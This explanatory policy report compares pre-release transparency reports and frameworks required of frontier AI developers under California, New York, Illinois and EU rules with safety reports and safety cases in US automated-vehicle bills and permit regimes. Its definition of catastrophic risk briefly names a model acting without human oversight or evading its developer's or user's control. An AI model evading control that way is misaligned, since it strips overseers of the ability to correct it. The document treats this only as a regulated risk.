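# Mandatory pre-release safety reports and cybersecurity plans for frontier AI developers

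## What a pre-release reporting duty is

A pre-release reporting duty legally requires the maker of a technology to report in writing, before the product reaches its users, how it tested the product and what it found. California has placed such a duty on the developers of the largest AI models since January 2026. New York and Illinois follow in January 2027, and the European Union has its own version. The idea is older in automated-vehicle policy, where US regulators began asking for safety assessments in 2016 and members of Congress soon drafted bills to require safety reports and cybersecurity plans. Most of those bills never became law, so experience with the vehicle model comes mostly from voluntary reports, state permits and other countries' approval systems.

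### Frontier models and the documents about them

The AI laws concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at the leading edge of capability. A developer trains a model with software that processes a very large amount of text, images or other data and gradually adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to improve its outputs. These learned numbers are the model weights. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission and without any filters the developer has put around it, so an AI company's cybersecurity plan is largely a plan for guarding the weights.

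"Leading edge" is too vague for a statute. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations of training, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. New York and Illinois use the same number. Computing power is only a proxy for what a model can do, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) instead defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed threshold, so that the boundary moves with the technology. That definition suits a survey of the field, but a company needs to know before it starts training whether a law will apply to it, and it can calculate the number of operations in advance.

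Deployment has a narrower meaning in these laws than in ordinary speech. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving the model to an outside tester or using it inside the company does not count, so a developer could use a new model for its own work for months without having to produce a release document. California separately requires large developers to send the state periodic summaries of the risks from internal use.

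A safety report is any document a developer must produce before release that states how it tested the system, what it found and why release is acceptable. Its official name is a transparency report in California, New York and Illinois, and a Model Report in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A safety case is more demanding than a safety report, which may be little more than a set of results. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, its author might claim that a model, offered only through the company's own service, gives no meaningful help to someone building a biological weapon. The author then breaks that claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each, so a critical reader can look for the step that fails. None of the three state laws requires a safety case.

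### Why governments ask

Outsiders can question a released model, but its answers reveal rather little of what the developer knows. The developer has seen how the model behaved before safeguards were added, which dangerous tasks it completed in testing, and how close the results came to the company's own danger thresholds.

Developers disclosed some of this information voluntarily in early 2025, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) collected the disclosures. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it reported a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stricter safeguards, meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or use weapons of mass destruction. Three months later, it added those safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out the need for them. Google reported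 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks and that a revision within months might reach the critical level. Members of the public would have had trouble learning this from using either product, and no law then required either company to disclose it.

Officials who write rules early, on thin evidence, may also find them useless, but harm may occur while they wait for firm evidence. The California report takes this "evidence dilemma" from an international scientific assessment of AI safety and favours policies that generate evidence. A reporting duty is one such policy, and it imposes a fairly small burden. It lets the people who understand the model best choose the tests and requires them to show what they did.

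The report calls this approach "trust but verify". Governments rely on developers' expertise, require disclosure, and give other people the means to check it. Bommasani and colleagues use history to argue for verification. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research into their products, and energy companies documented climate risks internally while the public debate went on without that knowledge. The researchers do not ascribe the same motives to AI companies. They argue only that a company is a poor sole judge of its own product when it alone holds the evidence and profits from one reading of it. They therefore combine disclosure with three other measures: third-party evaluation with legal protection for the testers, protection for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harmful events after release.

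### The five parts of a duty

Pre-release reporting laws that look nearly identical can work differently because each combines five separate choices: what triggers the duty, what the document must contain, who receives it, who checks it, and what happens if it is false or missing.

The trigger determines who must report and when. In California, a developer that has trained a model above the computing threshold must report when it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue including affiliates, have a fuller duty. Bommasani and colleagues call such thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommend that lawmakers keep the means to revise them. SB 53 does this by having the state's Department of Technology review the definitions every year. The department must consider, among other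 things, whether outsiders can verify that a company meets them.

The required content can range from a product description to a full account of testing. Under SB 53, every frontier developer must list items such as supported languages and intended uses, and large ones must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk.

The developer publishes the transparency report on its website and sends the summaries about internal use confidentially to California's Office of Emergency Services. Publication lets rival researchers spot weak tests, but the developer will have removed trade secrets and security details first. A confidential document can include more, but its value depends on whether the officials who receive it have the skill to understand it.

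Sources disagree about whether California's SB 53 lets the government verify what developers report. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the approach behind the law as empowering government bodies to verify companies' claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law offers "no systematic way to verify compliance" and that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. The organisation campaigns for stricter rules, but the statute supports it on this point. SB 53 has officials review reports of safety incidents but doesn't assign anyone to compare a transparency report with the tests behind it. Illinois goes further by requiring a yearly outside audit of large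 developers from 2028.

Sanctions give developers a reason to report accurately. All three state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith, and punish violations with civil penalties. How well these penalties deter depends on how reports are checked, because a prosecutor who never sees the underlying tests will seldom learn that a summary misdescribed them.

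### What the state can do on the day before release

Reporting is one of several ways to regulate a product before it reaches the market, and people often confuse them. The clearest difference between them is what an official could do on the last day before release.

Under a pure reporting duty, the official can read the developer's report once it arrives. The report may not be available before release, because the state laws let a developer publish its transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deployment. Even if the reported results are alarming, the reporting duty gives the official no power to hold the model back, though other laws might in an emergency. The EU's AI Office likewise receives a Model Report without having to approve the model.

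The United States regulates ordinary cars through self-certification. The manufacturer declares that a vehicle meets the federal motor vehicle safety standards and sells it without prior approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, can later buy the car, test it and order a recall. Before release, NHTSA has about as little power as an official who reads an AI developer's transparency report, but it has a safety standard to enforce and the AI official does not. A carmaker whose brakes fall short of the standard has broken the law even if it disclosed the problem, whereas an AI developer that truthfully reports an alarming test result has met its reporting duty.

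SB 53 offers a partial substitute by requiring large developers to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a standing document on how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. If a company promises in its framework not to release a model above some danger threshold, it would break the law by releasing one. But the company sets the threshold, and it may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

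Under type approval, a product cannot be sold until a regulator approves it, so the regulator can block a release by withholding approval. A carmaker that wants to sell a new model in the EU, for example, must first get a national authority, such as Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority, to approve the design.

Licensing controls who may carry on an activity. A company needs an operating licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to run a nuclear power station in the United States. The commission can refuse the licence or attach conditions, and can suspend it years later if the operator stops meeting them. A licence therefore places continuing obligations on a particular operator, unlike type approval, which applies to a design.

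New York and Illinois have a registration requirement that resembles licensing, but neither law sets out a safety test that the filing must pass. The amending bill for New York's law, published by the New York State Senate, bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains almost the same sentence. As enacted, the statement covers the company's names, addresses, principal owners and contact persons. Both states let the receiving office prescribe the form and ask for further information, so the requirement could grow.

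### From voluntary cards to statute

AI companies were publishing safety information well before any law required it. It became customary to release a model with a "model card" or "system card", a document on its capabilities, limits and test results; OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in March 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish frameworks that set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Of the five parts, the Seoul commitments had content and a public audience, but no official check or legal sanction.

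The first binding US rule came before Seoul, in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets the president demand information from industry, to make companies report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies had to describe their training plans, their protection of the weights and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules for regular reporting in September 2024 but never completed them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the state laws kept its threshold.

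In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and security, the bill would have required third-party audits and a means of shutting a model down, and would have imposed liability for catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it would restrict all uses of frontier AI alike, and convened the working group that wrote the California report. The report endorsed no bill, but SB 53, the statute that followed within months, drew on its principles. The legislature found, without naming any company, that the major developers already published frameworks as a matter of good practice but that "not all developers" were reporting consistently or sufficiently. New York's law uses almost the same wording.

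According to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, then signed the amendment containing them in March 2026. The amended text closely follows California's SB 53. Illinois built on both laws, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies the annual audit as the feature that distinguishes the Illinois law.

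| Jurisdiction | Instrument | Signature or adoption | Start of duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| New York | RAISE Act | 19 December 2025; amendment 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 |
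| European Union | AI Act, with a code of practice for general-purpose AI | Act in force 1 August 2024; code published 10 July 2025 | 2 August 2025 for general-purpose models |

In Europe, the AI Act binds developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable models. The code of practice, where the Model Report appears, is voluntary. A developer may follow it to show compliance with the Act, or show compliance some other way.

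No federal statute in the United States does what these state laws do, and developers may be governed by state law alone for some time. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws already amount to a national standard in practice, because a developer that releases a model nationwide also releases it in those states. However, an executive order of 11 December 2025 directs agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to the same law firm's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

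## Safety reports in automated-vehicle law

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together can handle all of the driving, at least within set conditions. Engineers call those conditions the operational design domain. A robotaxi's domain might be the surface streets of one city, in any weather but snow.

Federal vehicle standards in the United States cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but none tests how well a vehicle drives itself. A company that adds a driving system to an ordinary car and keeps the steering wheel and pedals can therefore sell the car without first showing a federal regulator that the system drives safely. Since 2016, regulators and members of Congress have tried to fill this gap with documents in which the maker explains why the system is safe.

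### The 2016 letter and the voluntary reports

NHTSA made the first attempt at requesting safety reports for automated vehicles in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy of September 2016. It asked each developer to send a safety assessment letter at least four months before testing a new automated system on public roads. The letter covered fifteen areas, including the operational design domain, how the system detects and responds to objects, what it does when something fails, cybersecurity, privacy and ethical choices. For each area, the company would state whether it met NHTSA's guidance or that the area did not apply, and a named official would sign the letter.

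The policy was guidance, so a company could ignore it without breaking the law. NHTSA could ask questions about a letter but could not delay a test because of one. The agency wrote that it might later make the letter mandatory by rule, and it listed approval before sale among the new powers Congress might consider, but neither happened. NHTSA also needed clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which limits how federal agencies collect information, before it could gather the letters routinely. Within a year the Trump administration had replaced the policy.

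The replacement, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, appeared in September 2017 and turned the letter into a voluntary safety self-assessment. It cut the fifteen areas to twelve by dropping privacy, ethical considerations, and registration and certification, and it removed the four-month wait. NHTSA encouraged companies to publish their assessments and linked to them on its website, but it made clear that they were optional and that it would not approve or reject them.

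The guidance let companies describe their methods without reporting their results. For example, a company could say it had tested the vehicle in simulation, on test tracks and on public roads without reporting how many tests the vehicle failed or what result would have stopped the launch.

In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road. Uber had not published a self-assessment at the time. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major accidents but does not regulate, found that Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk and never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Object detection is one of the twelve areas covered by the self-assessments, so a candid one might have exposed the omission if Uber had known about it.

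The board recommended in November 2019 that NHTSA make the assessments mandatory and evaluate them. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, told senators that some published assessments were well detailed while others read like marketing brochures. About sixteen companies had published an assessment by then, a small share of those testing on public roads. NHTSA has not made the assessments mandatory.

### The two bills of 2017

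Members of the U.S. Congress had meanwhile tried to make reporting compulsory. The *SELF DRIVE Act* (H.R. 3388, 2017) would have ordered the Department of Transportation to write a rule within 24 months requiring developers to submit a "safety assessment certification". The department would have decided which companies had to submit one and when they had to update it. The certification would have had to include test results and data showing that the vehicles were likely to maintain safety, worked as intended and had fail-safe features. As written, the bill was much more demanding than the 2016 letter, although it left the details to the department.

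Until the rule took effect, the bill would have required developers to send the letter described in the 2016 policy, or in any later guidance that required one. The House passed the bill on 6 September 2017. Six days later NHTSA replaced the policy with guidance that required no letter, so it is unclear what developers would have had to submit if the bill had become law that autumn.

The bill barred the department from making testing or deployment depend on its review of the certifications. The department would have kept its existing powers, including recalls, but gained no new power beyond writing the rule.

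The department had one indirect means of control, its power to refuse exemptions from safety standards. A vehicle without a steering wheel needs an exemption because it cannot meet some standards written for human drivers. H.R. 3388 would have raised the limit to as many as 100,000 exempt vehicles a year for each manufacturer. But it would have delayed most exemptions from crash-protection standards until a year after the department had issued both the certification rule and a plan for new safety standards. Applicants for the new exemption would also have had to supply test data showing that the feature was at least as safe as the standard required, or that the whole vehicle was at least as safe as one without an exemption. The bill would thus have let the department veto unusual vehicles but not a driving system in a conventional car.

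The Senate's counterpart, the U.S. Congress' *AV START Act* (2017), or S. 1885, had a more detailed reporting duty in its section 9. This duty would have taken effect 90 days after enactment without waiting for a rule. A manufacturer had to submit a safety evaluation report to the department when it tested a vehicle or system, and at least 90 days before selling it or otherwise putting it to commercial use. An update was due every year while the product remained on the market. Each report had to describe how the manufacturer was dealing with nine subjects:

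- system safety, including malfunctions and the sensing of pedestrians, cyclists and animals
- recording of performance and crash data
- cybersecurity, including weaknesses in suppliers' parts
- communication with the person in the vehicle, including how the system hands back control
- protection of occupants in a crash, whatever the seating layout
- the system's capabilities and limitations
- its behaviour after a crash that damages sensors or other critical parts
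- how its design takes account of traffic law
- the automated driving itself: the operational design domain, detection and response, the ability to reach a safe state after a malfunction, and performance in simulation, on test tracks and on roads

Only the last subject involved test results, and the bill set no passing standard for them. A manufacturer had to follow "a documented assessment, testing, and validation process" for every subject but could design that process itself.

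The Senate Commerce Committee strengthened the section before reporting the bill in November 2017. The original bill required the yearly update to disclose significant departures from expected performance, and the committee added a comparison with the safety of human-driven vehicles. It also replaced the "as soon as practicable" standard for publishing reports with a deadline of 60 days after receipt. Because the pre-sale report was due 90 days before sale, outsiders would have had at least 30 days to read it, with any trade secrets and confidential business information removed, before the vehicle went on sale. California's SB 53 does not guarantee outsiders any time to read a developer's report before the model is released.

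The department had to review every report and could demand more information, but it could not make manufacture, testing or sale conditional on that review. The 90 days therefore only gave it time to read the report. If officials found a serious gap, they could question the manufacturer and use the report in a defect investigation, because the bill preserved the use of the report's contents under existing vehicle-safety law. A senior company official also had to certify that, to their knowledge, the report contained no untrue statement of a material fact.

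Under another clause, the duty to report on a subject would end once a federal safety standard covering the same aspect of performance took effect. This suggests that the drafters saw the report as a temporary substitute for standards that nobody yet knew how to write.

These requirements never bound a manufacturer. Several Democratic senators objected that the bill's safety protections were too weak, the full Senate never voted on it, and both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2019. *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, a briefing by the law firm Sidley Austin, reports that a second SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in 2021, also failed.

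### The safety case in the 2026 bill

Bob Latta, the Ohio Republican who had sponsored H.R. 3388, introduced a third version on 5 February 2026. The U.S. Congress' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 7390, replaces the report with a safety case. A manufacturer could not sell an automated driving system, or a vehicle equipped with one, unless it had developed claims, supported by arguments and evidence, for its conclusion that the system "will not present an unreasonable risk of accidents, death, or injury". The safety case must include:

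- a description of the hardware and software, including braking, steering, computing, sensors, backups and the way the system fits into the vehicle
- a complete description of the operational design domain and of how the system performs each part of the driving task within it
- the engineering methods used, including every hazard analysis
- an analysis of safety performance, with the acceptance criteria that the manufacturer applied
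- an explanation of how the system anticipates and responds to potential crashes
- a description of any equipment that warns nearby road users when the vehicle is bringing itself to a safe stop
- an explanation of how the vehicle meets a list of competencies

The acceptance criteria improve on section 9 of AV START. They are the results that the manufacturer decided, possibly in advance, would count as safe enough. A reader who has them can ask whether they were too lenient and whether the vehicle met them.

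The competencies require a driving system to recognize the limits of its operational design domain, respond properly to pedestrians and cyclists, detect emergency vehicles and school buses, and obey traffic law. A system that relies on a person to take over when asked must give that person enough warning, and one that does not must be able to stop safely by itself. The same list also includes a description of the manufacturer's cybersecurity plan, although that is not a driving ability.

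Under the bill, the department would have to issue a safety standard by 30 September 2027 that requires a safety case for each version of a driving system. The bill does not define "version". If every small update counts as a new version, manufacturers that update their software often will spend much of their time revising safety cases, but if only major releases count, a safety case could become inaccurate after a series of small changes.

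Under H.R. 7390, the manufacturer would keep the safety case rather than file it, and would hand it over if NHTSA asked under section 30166 of the existing vehicle-safety law, which lets the agency demand records. NHTSA might request it before launch, after a crash, or never. The bill allows the department to set up a procedure for manufacturers to certify that they have completed a safety case, but officials would learn from this only that the document exists. The bill doesn't require publication either, so it would require less disclosure than AV START would have.

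In another respect, H.R. 7390 is stronger than the 2017 bills. Those bills forbade the department to make sale depend on its review. H.R. 7390 has no such clause, and it makes having an adequate safety case a condition of sale. If NHTSA requested a case and found no hazard analysis in it, the agency could argue that the manufacturer had been selling illegally. A complete but unconvincing case would be harder to challenge, because the manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria, selects the evidence and draws the conclusion. The obvious objection is that the company would assess its own safety case and then keep it to itself unless NHTSA requested it.

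The sponsors have mostly defended a national framework in general. Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* quotes Latta as saying that no federal framework exists while the technology advances quickly, and that the United States could set the global standard as it competes with China. Tesla and Honda supported the bill. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports resistance from unions. It also reports that Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who chaired the subcommittee handling the bill, argued that automated vehicles could save lives by reducing human error. These arguments are reasons for having federal rules, but not for letting a manufacturer keep its safety case instead of filing it. The better argument for that choice is consistency with the self-certification of ordinary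 cars.

But the comparison is loose, because a normal standard describes a repeatable test, such as stopping within a given distance. Adam Raviv, a Sidley Austin lawyer quoted in FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking*, expects the safety-case standard to be "very different from any of its predecessors". NHTSA could check that the document was complete, but it would have no agreed test for whether a vehicle responds "appropriately" to a cyclist.

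NHTSA has separately begun work on such tests. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, said in an interview that the agency plans to define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and measure them (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). He wants manufacturers to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle meets the requirements, and aims to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends. In July 2026 the agency was still preparing to ask for public comment. By then Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, had recalled thousands of vehicles after some drove through construction zones at speed, and its cars had repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. A company could be wrong in good faith about how its cars handle school buses, so a repeatable test would provide a check that a safety case alone lacks.

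H.R. 7390 also blurs the line between testing and release, because the department could let companies carry paying passengers or freight in vehicles still officially under evaluation. FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs* (2026) treats this as a major gain for driverless trucking, since a pilot programme could then earn money. The department would have to limit such operations so that they did not amount to deployment, and could cap the number of vehicles, mileage, revenue or duration.

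### The substitute and the state of the bill

Bilirakis drafted a replacement text, the U.S. Congress' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), dated 8 February. It requires the manufacturer's safety case to support the conclusion that the system "meets the need for motor vehicle safety". The practical difference from the original wording about unreasonable risk may be small, although the new wording looks vaguer, because existing law defines motor vehicle safety as protection against unreasonable risk of accidents, death and injury.

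The substitute also lists four things that a safety case *may* include: the company's safety management system, its procedure for assessing software changes before release, its monitoring of vehicles in use, and its process for learning from incidents. A manufacturer could include all of these anyway, so an optional list adds little. Making them optional is also strange, because a safety case describes a system at one moment and these processes would keep that description accurate after the next update. The substitute does correct a numbering error in the introduced bill, which had referred manufacturers to the wrong paragraph for the list of competencies.

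On 10 February the subcommittee sent the bill to the full Energy and Commerce Committee by 12 votes to 11, according to The Lobby News' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). The bill then stalled, and PolicySoup's legislative tracker, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), still listed it in committee in mid-August. By then the full committee had advanced a separate motor-vehicle bill with no major provisions on automated vehicles. H.R. 7390 will lapse unless it passes, alone or as part of a larger bill, before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

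A safety case for driverless trucks has more support. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee approved the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport bill, by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May 2026. Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026) reports that vote, but its headline is premature because the full House had not yet acted. The bill gives the department two years to write a standard under which truck makers would certify their own systems. According to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*, the maker must argue that its system is at least as safe as a human-driven truck. This test is clearer than "unreasonable risk", although the parties could still argue about which human drivers and roads to use for the comparison.

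### Where an official must approve first

In California, the state decides whether a company can test or deploy automated vehicles on public roads. Since 2018 its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has issued separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which allows members of the public to use the vehicles. A company that wants to charge robotaxi passengers also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission. An applicant for a deployment permit must describe the conditions in which the vehicles are designed to drive (the operational design domain), summarize its testing, and certify that it considers the vehicles safe for public roads. The DMV can refuse the permit, restrict where and when the vehicles drive, and suspend permission later, as it did with the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023.

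The DMV began revising these rules in April 2025 and was still revising them in 2026. Its proposal would open the permits to heavy trucks, set minimum test mileages before a company could move to the next stage, and require a safety case from companies that want to operate without a driver. This safety case resembles the one in H.R. 7390, but its place in the process differs because a California official would have it when deciding whether to allow the vehicles on the road. H.R. 7390's limits on state law could override some of that state authority.

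Waymo built much of its business in California under the permit system, so binding review has not kept driverless cars off the road there. That does not prove the review made the cars safer, and the DMV depends heavily on what applicants tell it.

Regulators in the European Union get more evidence. Under Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, adopted in August 2022, a manufacturer seeking approval for a fully automated vehicle submits a description of the system, its hazard analysis and its test evidence. The national approval authority, or a technical service working for it, then assesses the safety concept, audits the company's safety management and runs its own tests. The regulation gives an indicative benchmark of one death per ten million hours of operation, though manufacturers may justify other criteria. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the benchmark would be one death per 300 million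 miles, compared with very roughly one per 80 million on American roads. The EU initially limited these approvals to small series, which for passenger cars meant at most 1,500 of one type a year.

United Nations rules work similarly. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that drive a car within its lane on motorways, at first only up to 60 kilometres an hour. Countries that apply the regulation recognize one another's approvals, but the United States does not take part. The manufacturer gives the authority formal documents and keeps more sensitive analysis on its own premises, where assessors can inspect it before deciding whether to approve the system. H.R. 7390 also leaves documents with the manufacturer, but it doesn't provide for any decision that would require an official to read them. Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive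 Pilot under the UN regulation in December 2021.

In January 2026 the UN's working party on automated vehicles endorsed a draft regulation for automated driving systems in general. It combines a safety case with an audit of the manufacturer's safety management system, which the American substitute would leave optional.

| Instrument | What the maker produces | When | What the agency can do | Has it bound anyone? |
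|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Automated Vehicles Policy (2016) | Safety assessment letter on 15 areas, sent to NHTSA | Four months before road testing | Ask questions | No; guidance only |
| *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* (2017) | Voluntary self-assessment on 12 areas, for the public | No deadline | Link to it | No; guidance only |
| SELF DRIVE Act, H.R. 3388 (2017) | Safety assessment certification with test results, sent to the department | Left to a later rule | Review it, but not make testing or deployment depend on the review | No; passed the House only |
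| AV START Act, S. 1885, section 9 (2017) | Safety evaluation report on nine subjects, sent to the department | At testing, 90 days before sale, then yearly | Review it, ask for more and publish it, but not make sale depend on the review | No; no Senate vote |
| SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, H.R. 7390 | Safety case for each version, kept by the maker | Before sale | Request it | No; in committee in August 2026 |
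| BUILD America 250 Act, H.R. 8870 (2026) | Safety case for driverless trucks, with certification to the department | Under a standard due two years after enactment | Write the standard that makers certify against | No; approved in committee in May 2026 |
| California driverless permits (since 2018; under revision from 2025) | Permit application, with a safety case under the proposed revision | Before driverless testing and again before deployment | Refuse, restrict or suspend | Yes |
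| EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 | System description, hazard analysis and test evidence | Before approval | Audit, test and refuse | Yes |
| UN Regulation No. 157 (in force 2021) | Formal documents, with further analysis open to inspection | Before approval | Inspect, test and refuse | Yes, in countries that apply it |

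## What frontier AI laws require before release

Developers of frontier AI models already have to report in California and the EU, whereas the federal vehicle bills never took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine finds that all three state laws share a core template, so a developer that complies in California has done most of the work needed to comply with the other two, though a few small differences in wording matter.

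### One framework and many reports

All four regimes pair a standing framework for all of a developer's frontier models with a separate report on each model it releases. The report describes what happened when the developer applied the framework to that model.

Under the state laws, only large frontier developers need a framework. The statute, as AGORA reproduces it, lists ten subjects the framework must cover. The company must describe how it uses national and international standards, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, and reviews those thresholds and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses one extensively inside the company. It must also cover its use of outside assessors, its security for unreleased model weights, its response to safety incidents, its internal governance, the risks of using its models internally, and how it updates the framework and decides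 when a changed model needs a new report.

California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" these subjects. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is stricter, requiring the company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A general statement of method would satisfy California's wording more easily, so a company that wants one framework for both states should write it to New York's standard.

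A company's own framework largely determines how informative its transparency report will be. The report has to summarize the risk assessments carried out under that framework, and the state laws prescribe no tests. A company whose framework requires months of trials with biologists must summarize those trials, while a company whose framework requires only a multiple-choice test of biological knowledge can summarize just that test.

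Still, the two layers have an advantage over the safety case in the 2026 vehicle bill, H.R. 7390. That bill would let a manufacturer keep its acceptance criteria and results in the same unpublished file, and anyone who later saw the file might not know which came first. An AI developer has to publish its framework, so outsiders can see the thresholds before the results. The laws weaken this advantage somewhat by allowing developers 30 days to publish a changed framework. A company could raise a threshold, release a model that would have exceeded the old one, and wait up to 30 days after the change to publish it and its justification.

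The EU's code of practice has the same two layers and calls the standing document a Safety and Security Framework. A company can write one document for both the EU and the US. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that tests AI models, draws mainly on the EU code but also on SB 53 and existing company policies.

### Which developers have to report

Under California law, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold of 10^26 operations. It does not have to publish a transparency report until it deploys the model. Whether it counts as a large frontier developer depends on its revenue in the previous calendar year.

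Revenue is easy to check, but it is an odd measure of danger. A new laboratory that has raised billions of dollars and sold almost nothing could train one of the most capable models in the world without counting as a large frontier developer, so it would not need a framework or have to report any risk assessment. California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but the revenue test would also exempt this well-funded laboratory at the frontier from those requirements.

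New York's law originally applied to developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing, according to *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy think tank. An amendment replaced that test with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The New York law covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, and it exempts accredited New York colleges and universities when they do academic research.

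The EU's AI Act applies more broadly. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the EU threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation. The Act has no revenue threshold, so a well-funded laboratory with no sales would have the full set of duties if it put its model on the European market.

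Only companies that sign the code of practice promise to write a Model Report. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A developer that does not sign must still evaluate its model, reduce systemic risks and keep technical documentation, including test results. The AI Office can obtain this documentation but has to request it, which puts it in roughly the same position as NHTSA under H.R. 7390.

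### What the state reports contain

In all three states, every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish the same seven items for a new model: its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces (such as text, images or sound), its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Most of this would appear on an ordinary product page. None of it shows whether the model is dangerous, or even whether the developer tested it.

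Large frontier developers must add summaries of four things:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that they made under their framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- other steps they took to follow the framework for this model

SB 53 requires only large frontier developers to summarize their risk assessments in their transparency reports, so the report required of a company below the revenue threshold contains little about safety. The Future of Privacy Forum's account of the law combines the requirements for large developers with those for all frontier developers, and mistakenly says that every frontier developer must summarize its risk assessments.

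Even for large developers, the summaries need only cover catastrophic risk, which the three laws define narrowly. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information available in much the same form from public sources other than AI models.

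The condition about human oversight seems to exclude an attack on a power grid from the definition if a hacker directs the model at each step, however much damage the attack does, unless the model also evades someone's control. So it is unclear whether SB 53 would have required Google's 2025 warning about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which concerned the model's usefulness to human attackers. Developers may test for such uses anyway and publish the results, but a company that left them out would have a reasonable legal argument.

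The statutes also do not specify how long or detailed a summary must be. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that lawmakers removed requirements to disclose testing as they narrowed California's earlier proposals into SB 53. A large developer must therefore summarize what it found but need not publish the test questions, scoring method or raw results. SB 53 encourages, but explicitly does not require, disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice.

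A developer can put all of this in the system card that it would have published anyway. This keeps the cost of compliance low, but a long system card from a large company may contain far more than the law requires. Illinois adds its own requirement that the four summaries be available in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". Researchers could then collect and compare the claims more easily, but they could not verify a test score without the evidence behind it.

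### The European Model Report

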